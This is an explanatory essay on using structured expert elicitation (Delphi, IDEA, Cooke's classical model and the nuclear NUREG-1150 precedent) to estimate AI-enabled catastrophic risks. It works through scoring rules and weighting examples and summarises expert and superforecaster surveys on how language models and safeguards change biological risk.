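# Structured expert elicitation as a substitute for data on novel AI-enabled catastrophic harms

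## What expert elicitation is and why data run out

Structured expert elicitation is a way of collecting numerical judgments from experts under a fixed procedure meant to reduce bias and record the experts' reasons. Engineers and regulators use it when they need a probability but have too few observations to calculate one. A company about to release an advanced AI model, or a government choosing which safeguards to require, wants to know how likely the model is to help somebody start an epidemic or carry out a destructive worldwide cyberattack. There is no record of such events from which to calculate that probability.

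Part of the demand for numbers comes from law. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks developers to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists, reports that there is no settled view of what those methods are. Rules in older industries are more specific. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

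Data exist for some AI harms. Fraud and common cybercrime were widespread before language models existed, and AI adds to incidents that police and insurers already count. Murray and colleagues mention one analysis of AI-assisted attacks that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. Jackson and colleagues list faults in such records: selective reporting, damage figures that differ widely between sources, and vulnerability databases that typically omit AI's part in an attack even where other sources confirm it. They also expect clean comparisons between attacks with and without AI to become harder to find, since attackers who work without AI will become scarce. Still, a forecast that AI will multiply fraud losses tenfold could soon be checked against recorded losses.

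Engineered pandemics and loss of human control over an AI system don't produce a regular supply of outcomes against which to check forecasts, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten can stand for decades without anyone noticing. Estimates of these harms have to rely mostly on expert elicitation.

### The basic terms

An elicitation is structured if it follows a set procedure. For example, twenty epidemiologists might answer the same precisely worded question and give written reasons, after which the organisers combine the answers by a rule fixed in advance. A minister who telephones a trusted adviser follows no such procedure. The main protocols (Delphi, IDEA and Roger Cooke's classical model) differ in how much the experts talk to one another and in how the organisers weight their answers.

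Baseline risk is the estimated risk without the AI capability in question. Uplift is the increase in an actor's success, reach or speed that comes from access to an AI system. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) started from a 25% chance that a cybercrime group succeeds in developing and deploying malware without a language model. Their cybersecurity experts thought that the models of early 2025 would raise this to between 30% and 35%, an uplift of five to ten percentage points.

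A conditional forecast is a probability that assumes a stated condition holds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% on the condition that AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Experts could give the second estimate without predicting whether AI would meet that condition. If the condition never comes true, nobody can score the forecast.

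Some of the people who answer such questions are superforecasters, generalists who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments. A typical one might have no training in biology but years of good predictions about elections and wars. Superforecasters earn the title partly by being well calibrated, which means that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about ten of them.

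Calibration alone is a weak test. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who answers "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also depends on how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones. In its common form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the day stays dry, the same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 each time.

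The analyst averages these scores over many questions. Someone who believes the chance of an event is *p* but reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Squaring therefore makes honest reporting the best strategy, at least for forecasters who care only about their average.

### What quiet years can teach

Suppose one analyst puts the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. If an event must cause at least 100,000 deaths to count, the first estimate implies at least 300 expected deaths a year and the second at least 1,500. It seems natural to wait and see who is right.

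If the annual risk *r* is constant and the years are independent, the probability of *n* years without an event is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For ten years, this is 0.997¹⁰, or 97.0%, under the lower figure of 0.3%, and 0.985¹⁰, or 86.0%, under the higher figure of 1.5%. Both analysts expected a quiet decade, so observing one only weakly favours the lower figure. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of that evidence, is 97.0 divided by 86.0, or 1.13. An observer who initially considered the two figures equally likely would be 53% confident in the lower one after a quiet decade.

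Each further quiet year multiplies the ratio by only 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. The observer would need about 190 quiet years to reach ten to one, a fairly modest standard of proof. Even if the lower figure were correct, there would be a 43% chance of an epidemic in that time. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for two centuries, but AI capabilities change within months.

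An actual epidemic would be much more informative, because one in a given year would favour the higher figure by five to one. But the estimate was supposed to help prevent an epidemic. Jackson and colleagues find the same difficulty at the centre of AI risk modelling. Nobody can show that a model is valid without outcomes to check it against, and the model is meant to help avoid those outcomes.

Waiting a year won't show which forecaster is better, either. If no epidemic occurs, the analyst who said 0.3% earns a Brier score of 0.000009 and the one who said 1.5% earns 0.000225. Both scores are nearly perfect, and they differ far less than the 0.09 and 0.49 in the rain example. A third analyst who called the epidemic impossible would beat them both with a score of zero. As long as nothing happens, lower forecasts always score better, whatever the true risk. Evidence that a forecaster deserves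 trust on such a question therefore has to come from other questions whose answers arrive soon enough to check.

### Tests, trials and analogues

Researchers have other evidence about AI and catastrophic harm. The most plentiful kind comes from benchmarks, which test a model's capabilities on a fixed set of problems. Jackson and colleagues regard benchmark results as useful signs that a capability exists but poor measures of how likely or how damaging its use would be.

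In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the number of hostile actors, the attempts each actor makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To use invented numbers, if ten groups each make one attempt every five years and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the expected number of successes is 0.02 a year. An AI model would double that number by doubling the success rate or by leading ten more groups to try. No virology test measures how many more groups would try.

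Someone has to estimate the missing factors, as Luca Righetti did in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). Righetti started from a hypothetical result in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti concluded that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the change in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, a figure no capability test could have provided. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians, though with high uncertainty. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring about the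 reasoning, but less so than eleven independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis.

Laboratory trials come closer to the conditions of a real attack than tests answered on a screen. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial of whether access to language models helps novices do molecular biology with actual materials at the bench. Yet a novice who completes a laboratory task under supervision is still far from being able to carry out an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* recounts that Active Site wanted forecasters to record in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. This is a sensible precaution because it stops people from deciding what a result means only after they have seen it, but estimating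 the risk of an epidemic from laboratory skill still requires judgment.

Historical analogues involve real attackers but not the technology at issue. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its 1993 attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo failed. People who know the biology and the history would have to judge whether a good AI assistant would have removed the only obstacle that stopped the cult or just the first of several, and they may well disagree.

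Elicitation connects the other evidence to the harm, and it is no better than that evidence. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed answers without data to anchor them. They also warn that heavy use of elicitation can move the uncertainty into subjective judgment, where it may be harder to see, and they treat the practice partly as compensation for inadequate tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff are similarly cautious in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024). They say elicitation is not a substitute for collecting data, but recommend it as an alternative where further data collection or modelling is impractical. They say it evaluates and combines what the technical community already knows and does not necessarily create knowledge.

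### The nuclear precedent

That guidance is based on decades of use. Nuclear safety is the main field where official risk assessments already use elicited numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used elicitation to estimate how often reactors have accidents in which they lose their coolant. License applicants have used it to estimate earthquake hazard at reactor sites and the chance of volcanic activity at a proposed waste repository.

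The landmark study is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks*, known to specialists as NUREG-1150, which covered five American power plants and was published in final form in December 1990. In 1978 a review committee had criticised an earlier assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and a second committee criticised the first draft of NUREG-1150. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, a paper from the project, presents the formal elicitation procedure as a response to both criticisms. All risk analysts rely on judgment somewhere, but it was new to collect it by explicit rules and record the reasons.

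The questions concerned physical events that engineers had seldom or never observed at full scale. The panels estimated, for example, the pressure at which a containment building fails and the chance that hydrogen burns before molten fuel breaches the reactor vessel. The project staff used the panels only for quantities that were highly uncertain, mattered to the total risk and lacked widely accepted data. For many of the other quantities, they had statistics from operating plants.

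The comparison with AI is weakest here because the reactor experts were filling gaps in a chain of events that engineers understood fairly well. Reactor components also don't adapt to defeat safeguards the way human attackers do. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor fit for general-purpose AI systems. Even for reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised caution about estimated risks at or below one in ten million per reactor-year, because events left out of the analysis could matter more than those it included.

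The procedure is less dated. The Commission assembled seven panels of three to ten experts each, drawn from industry, universities, the regulator and the regulator's contractors. Specialists in decision analysis trained the experts, warned them about overconfidence and had them practise on almanac questions with known answers. The experts then had between one and four months to study the issues and run their own calculations. At a final meeting they discussed their methods but not their numbers, because people tend to move towards the group's view without noticing. The interviews that followed were private and, with few exceptions, took one expert at a time. Staff turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution, which the expert checked. They averaged the distributions with equal weights because many studies had found that this simple rule performed best. Cooke's classical model,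 which weights experts by measured performance, casts doubt on that conclusion.

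## The Delphi, IDEA and Cooke protocols and how they have been tested

Delphi panelists, unlike the experts in NUREG-1150, see a summary of one another's estimates and revise their own. Under the IDEA protocol, they also debate the estimates. In Cooke's classical model, an expert who does badly on test questions can lose all influence on the result. The main evidence for using these protocols on questions nobody can answer comes from trials on questions with known answers.

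### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer devised the Delphi method in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) presents it as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts, through repeated questionnaires with controlled feedback in between. Their panel had seven members: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need for a devastating attack on the United States. The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. The gap between the highest and lowest answers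 shrank from a hundredfold to about twofold, but nobody could check whether the answers had become more accurate.

A Delphi study begins with a questionnaire that each panelist answers alone. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the quartiles (the values that bound the middle half of the answers), and the panelists answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it. After the last round, the organisers calculate a group answer, normally the median.

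In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) matches each feature of Delphi to a fault of ordinary meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people, who sway a meeting by talking the most, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback cuts out "noise", Dalkey's word for conversation that serves the members' interests but does nothing to solve the problem. Calculating the group's answer instead of negotiating it reduces the pressure to conform, and panelists who still disagree at the end count towards the result.

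Some Delphi organisers fix the number of rounds beforehand, while others continue until the answers settle. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that the spread of answers usually narrows with each round, with most of the narrowing between the first and second. Further rounds therefore tend to change little, and they are slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who tried language models as panelists in *Scalable Delphi*, say that a three-round study with human panelists usually takes three to four months.

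### Tests of Delphi

Part of any benefit comes from taking the median of the group's first answers, before any feedback. If the true answer lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is. The same holds in reverse, so the median is always at least as accurate as half of the group. It is an open question whether the extra rounds improve on it.

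Dalkey's team ran its main experiments at RAND in 1968 and collected about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. The subjects were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, and they answered questions taken from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could estimate them from other things they knew, which Dalkey considered a fair imitation of expert opinion. Their first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After feedback, the group median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and didn't change on 80. When the median moved, it therefore improved 64% of the time. This was a modest gain, and the answers converged much more than they became more accurate.

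Delphi also did somewhat better than ordinary discussion. Dalkey divided ten graduate students into two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by questionnaire and ten by face-to-face discussion. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and the discussions on 7, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap was larger in a study by Campbell, which Dalkey reports. Students forecast 16 economic indicators, and the Delphi groups beat groups that worked however they liked by 13 to 2. When the Delphi groups then met to discuss some of the indicators and agree on an answer, their forecasts got worse in seven cases out of nine. The same kind of discussion improved the other groups' forecasts in six cases out of nine, so discussion seems to do most harm when a group has already pooled its answers well.

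Dalkey explained the improvement by comparing panelists who kept their first answers with those who changed them. Those who kept their answers were more accurate on average, and the group's average shifted towards them as the others moved towards the group. But an answer's distance from the median was a much better predictor of how far its author would move than its distance from the truth. Dalkey called these two forces the "pull of the median" and the pull of the true, and concluded that the panels had converged more than their gain in accuracy justified.

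Convergence among experts can mean little, as an invented example shows. Five experts put the chance of an event at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. After seeing that the median is 1%, each moves halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale, to about 0.3%, 0.7%, 1%, 2.2% and 4.5%. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest falls from 200 to about 14, but the median hasn't moved and the experts have learned only what the others think. In Dalkey's data, close agreement in the first round went with smaller errors, but agreement after feedback was weaker evidence of accuracy.

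The kind of feedback panelists receive seems to matter. In Dalkey's experiments, asking panelists with outlying answers for their reasons and circulating those reasons did not help. But when Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, gave panelists a relevant fact along with the median and quartiles, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount. This makes sense if panels improve by learning, because the students had no sources to consult during the experiments and so probably had few facts to offer one another.

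A few years later, RAND published Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment*, which argued that nobody should use Delphi, RAND's own method, until experiments had validated its principles. That seems too strict for a regulator who has to set a rule this year, because the usual alternative is a committee, and committees did no better in these experiments. Sackman's objection is stronger against people who present a panel's final agreement as an empirical finding.

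### IDEA

The IDEA protocol grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Its developers later tested the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament launched in 2011 by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to carry out its four steps (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Murray and colleagues follow the protocol in their work on AI-enabled cyberattacks.

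The organisers recruit 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, not only eminent ones, because age, publications and reputation have proved poor guides to who will judge well. In the Investigate step, each expert studies the questions and answers them privately. Experts may consult any document or outsider, but not one another. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background figures until the experts have given their first answers, because people anchor on numbers they have just read, even irrelevant ones.

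For each question about a quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then state how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first because people who start with a best guess tend to set their bounds too close to it, and because starting with the extremes makes them think about how the answer could turn out very low or very high. The word "plausible" discourages safe but useless bounds such as 0% and 100%. For the probability of a single event, the organisers drop the confidence rating, since experts would have to say how probable they think a probability is.

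Experts who choose different confidence levels produce ranges that nobody can compare directly. The analyst therefore stretches or shrinks each range to a common level:

new lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Here *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* are the expert's lower and upper bounds, *C* is the stated confidence and *S* is the common level. Suppose an expert estimates that 35% of novices could complete a laboratory task and is 70% confident that the figure is between 27% and 50%. To rescale this range to 90% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 90/70, or about 1.29. The lower bound becomes 35 − 8 × 1.29, or about 24.7%, and the upper bound becomes 35 + 15 × 1.29, or about 54.3%.

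Experts choose a confidence level for their range, and an analyst afterwards converts the range to a set level. Hemming and colleagues cite research showing that experts are less overconfident with this approach than when they have to aim for a set level from the start.

The formula works less well close to zero. If an expert gives a best guess of 1% and a range of 0.1% to 5% with 60% confidence, rescaling the range to 90% confidence gives a lower bound of −0.35%. The analyst has to cut this off at zero, so the expert now seems to consider zero plausible, even though their lowest plausible value was 0.1%. Hemming and colleagues treat the rescaled ranges mainly as an aid to discussion and tell experts to correct any that misrepresent their views. These corrections are particularly important for rare harms.

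In the Discuss step, the experts see a graph of everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, which protects dissenters from group pressure. The analyst combines these estimates, usually by averaging the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately.

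Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, illustrate a flaw in averaging experts' bounds. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging the two full probability distributions would spread the probability over both ranges. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the debate but keep the simpler rule of averaging bounds because experts understand it and it doesn't require the analyst to guess the shape of each distribution.

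The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield, by contrast seeks consensus. Experts again start with private judgments and discuss them with a facilitator, but they then agree on a single probability distribution, meant to describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The distribution gives a decision-maker one well-argued answer, but the method depends heavily on the facilitator to keep a forceful expert from dictating the result.

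### Tests of IDEA

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Surveyors later measured it at 0.14. The first-round guesses averaged 10.16 because one participant had given a very high figure. After the discussion, three participants changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The discussion evidently corrected a large mistake, but the median would have removed most of the error without any discussion, because everyone else had already answered 0.50 or less.

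Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) report a broader test in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a remote case study in natural resource management. Pooled judgments almost always beat those of individuals, and feedback, discussion and revision improved both. Pooling seems to improve judgments more than discussion does, as it did in Dalkey's experiments.

One of Dalkey's experiments came close to testing the IDEA sequence. Twenty-three people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and privately answered a third time. After the discussions, the overall median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight. Hemming and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence from the forecasting tournament that adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi makes answers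 more accurate.

The two results may not conflict. Tournament forecasters could look things up and share what they found, while Dalkey's subjects had only their memories. Real questions are also more ambiguous than almanac questions. Two forecasters who disagree about whether a government will "fall" may be using the word differently, and a short conversation can settle that. Discussion probably helps most when panelists know different things or interpret the question differently.

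### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA are designed to improve each judgment, whereas the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, is designed to identify whose judgments deserve attention. Analysts have since used the classical model for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets, and throughout the long eruption of the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

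Every expert answers a set of seed questions, often about ten, alongside the study's main questions. One seed question in an American study of food-borne illness asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The 48 experts did not know the answer, which was 200, but the analysts could find it. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

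These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares these expected shares, *p*, with the shares observed over the seed questions, *s*, and measures the discrepancy as the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least as large a discrepancy by chance. For *N* seed questions, the analyst calculates this probability by comparing 2*N* times the discrepancy with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

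Suppose there are ten seed questions, and the true value falls in one expert's four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times. This is close to what a calibrated expert would achieve, so the score is 0.68. A second expert's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained nine. This expert's score is 0.0018, almost 400 times lower.

Calibration alone is a weak test, so the information score rewards narrow ranges. It measures how far an expert's distribution departs from a flat one over the span of values the panel considered. If that span is 0 to 100, an expert whose three numbers are 10, 50 and 90 gives almost no information and scores 0.04, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

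An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. If the cautious expert has the good calibration score and the precise expert has the bad one, the products are 0.025 and 0.002, and the cautious expert gets 92% of the weight. Calibration scores vary so much more than information scores that an expert can hardly gain weight just by sounding certain. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight. They choose the minimum that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

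Seed questions have also shown how badly most experts judge their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate, even though the questions came from their own fields. Experts can fail this test by putting their ranges in the wrong place, but the familiar fault is making them too narrow. Readers should usually treat a single expert's 90% range for an unfamiliar risk as too narrow.

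### Performance weights against equal weights

To justify using seed questions, the classical model has to outperform a simple equal-weighted average of the experts' distributions, which doesn't need them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. But that comparison favours performance weights because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result.

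The decision analyst Robert Clemen asked whether the advantage of performance weights would hold on questions that had not been used to set them. The ideal test would use the study's real questions, but their answers seldom become known. Clemen instead removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and scored the prediction for the removed question. Performance weights scored better in 9 of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights when they extended the test to 28 studies, but not when they extended it to 40.

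Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his coin example, one expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, so each expert deserves half the weight. Removing one tail leaves an extra head, which makes the first expert look four times as good as the second. The reweighted panel gives tails a chance of only 32%, and the test then scores the panel on the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite mistake. Over ten tosses, the panel appears about 100 times worse than with its original weights.

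The bias is real, but the example also shows that weights based on a few questions are unstable. Colson and Cooke themselves note that dropping a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. They also question how closely Lin and Cheng's calculations match those of the standard software.

Colson and Cooke's test sets the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scores them on the rest. With ten seed questions, eight set the weights and two test them, and the analyst repeats this for all 45 possible test pairs. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

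Performance weighting outscores equal weighting because it produces narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted combinations in the 49 studies were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.54, but considerably more informative. Someone choosing between two treatments might welcome that trade, while someone responsible for preventing the worst case might prefer a wider range that is more likely to contain it. A further caveat is that Cooke invented the combined score on which performance weighting wins and is an author of both studies, although the data are public.

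Results on other measures are more persuasive for that reason. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, which made 75 million predictions from every split of the seed questions in 62 studies. The median of the performance-weighted combination was closer to the truth 74% of the time, although the classical model's scores don't directly reward accurate medians. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions. By that measure, most of the gain came from combining full distributions, since equal weighting gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting. On the salmonella question, the average of the experts' medians was 533, while both kinds of combined distribution had medians close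 to the true figure of 200.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and recalculated the scores. If luck explained the differences between experts, the shuffled scores would resemble the real ones. They did not, and the odds against such a mismatch arising by chance were at least a million to one. Performance weights helped most when the best expert on a panel was very good, but equal weights sometimes did better. In one study from San Diego, equal weights did better however many seed questions the analysts used to set the performance weights.

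Equal weighting in NUREG-1150 was therefore reasonable, but performance weights would probably have given somewhat more precise estimates if the staff could have found suitable seed questions.

### Using the protocols for AI-enabled catastrophes

Suitable seed questions are much harder to find for AI risk. The salmonella question belonged to a study of food-borne illness, so experts who answered it well showed some of the skill the study needed. Hemming and colleagues consider performance on closely related tasks the best guide to an expert's judgment, but it is unclear what counts as closely related to an AI-enabled epidemic. The organisers could ask about the size of past outbreaks, the number of laboratory accidents in a given year or a language model's unpublished score on a biology test. An epidemiologist might answer the outbreak question very well but have no idea how many groups would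 attempt an attack. Performance weights would then give the epidemiologist a lot of influence over the estimate of attempted attacks, despite no evidence of skill on that question.

Breaking the risk into factors helps because experts can be weighted separately for each one. Their answers to questions about laboratory work could determine their weights for estimating whether an attempt would succeed, and their answers about past terrorist groups could determine their weights for estimating how many would try. The factors that AI changes remain a problem because few questions about how attackers behave with capable AI systems have known answers. Testing experts on last year's models might even reward them for knowing about systems that no longer matter. Jackson and colleagues mention the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one obstacle to modeling AI risk with Bayesian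 networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities.

Seed questions also usually concern quantities, and the score depends on whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges, whereas surveys about catastrophes often call for a single small probability. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth nine times out of ten has not shown that they can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. Ten seed questions about events that rare could not show it either, because most likely none of the events would occur.

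In these conditions it seems wise for organisers to start with equal weights and calculate performance weights as a check. If the two results are close, the choice of weights matters little. If they differ by a factor of ten, readers should know that the answer depends on whether skill at the seed questions carries over to the target questions.

Delphi and IDEA don't need seed questions, but their second rounds are harder to interpret when nobody will learn the true answer. Dalkey could measure how much of the movement in the almanac experiments was towards the truth, whereas a panel on AI-enabled epidemics would show only that its answers had moved closer together. Conformity may also be a greater danger on such a panel than among the students in Dalkey's experiments, because specialists in a small field often know one another's published views and may recognise the author of an anonymous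 estimate.

Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing each expert's second estimate along with the group average. Organisers working on AI risk should also publish the first estimates and ask experts to explain any change. If an expert lowers an estimate from 5% to 1% after learning that novices in a trial kept failing at one laboratory step, readers can judge whether that fact justifies the change. They would have no such evidence to assess if the expert had moved to 1% because that was the median.

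## Surveys of experts and superforecasters on AI-enabled biological risk

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was and how advances in language models would change their answers. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., July 2025) reported the results.

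The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, 11 only in biosecurity and 8 only in laboratory research. Nearly four in five had a doctorate, and biology and medicine were the most common fields of study. The superforecasters had built their forecasting records in geopolitical tournaments.

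Everyone estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, an account of a later survey by the institute, say that "human-caused" covers laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases. The estimates therefore include some risk unrelated to terrorists or chatbots.

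### The conditional forecasts

Respondents first gave an unconditional forecast, then a new forecast for each of thirteen hypothetical capability results, assuming AI had achieved that result in the first quarter of 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

This scenario raised the median expert's forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%, and several other capabilities raised it by a similar amount. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

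There was a lot of disagreement behind these medians. The institute's charts show 95% confidence intervals, but these indicate how much the median might shift with another sample of similar people, not how widely the answers varied. For 46 experts, the interval runs from roughly the 17th lowest answer to the 30th, so it leaves out the most extreme answers. The spread is clearer in the later survey, in which Parry and colleagues asked 77 people, 30 of them superforecasters, about a slightly broader event. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

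### What safeguards would change

The institute also asked respondents to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. In the 50% case, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. Respondents then considered two protections. In the first, AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its safeguards, and would protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving help it should refuse). In the second, major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and screen their orders. With both protections in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%. In the 10% case, the combination also brought the risk close to the unconditional forecast.

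On these medians, the protections remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability added. A policymaker can learn from the comparison without trusting either risk estimate, because an error that inflates both by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. For example, if the experts overestimate tenfold how many people would attempt an attack, and attacks account for nearly all of the risk, the true risks would be 0.125% without the protections and 0.04% with them. The protections would still cut the risk by about two-thirds.

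Other mistakes don't cancel, because an expert who overrates how well DNA companies can recognise a dangerous order will also overrate the protections. A ratio also cannot show whether the protections are worth their cost, since a fall from 1.25% to 0.4% would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, but only 85 if both estimates are ten times too high. The 0.4% assumes both protections are in place, so it is little help to a government that can adopt only one, or that cannot stop companies in other countries from releasing their models for download.

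### What the conditions mean

Respondents gave the 0.3% without any condition, so it includes whatever chance they saw that AI would reach the capability and is not quite a baseline risk. A forecaster's unconditional risk must be the average of the risks with and without the capability, weighted by how likely the capability is. Someone who answers 0.3% unconditionally and 1.5% with the capability cannot consistently give the capability more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. This limit doesn't strictly apply to medians, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people. But most respondents expected the virology result to come after 2030, so the two figures are compatible.

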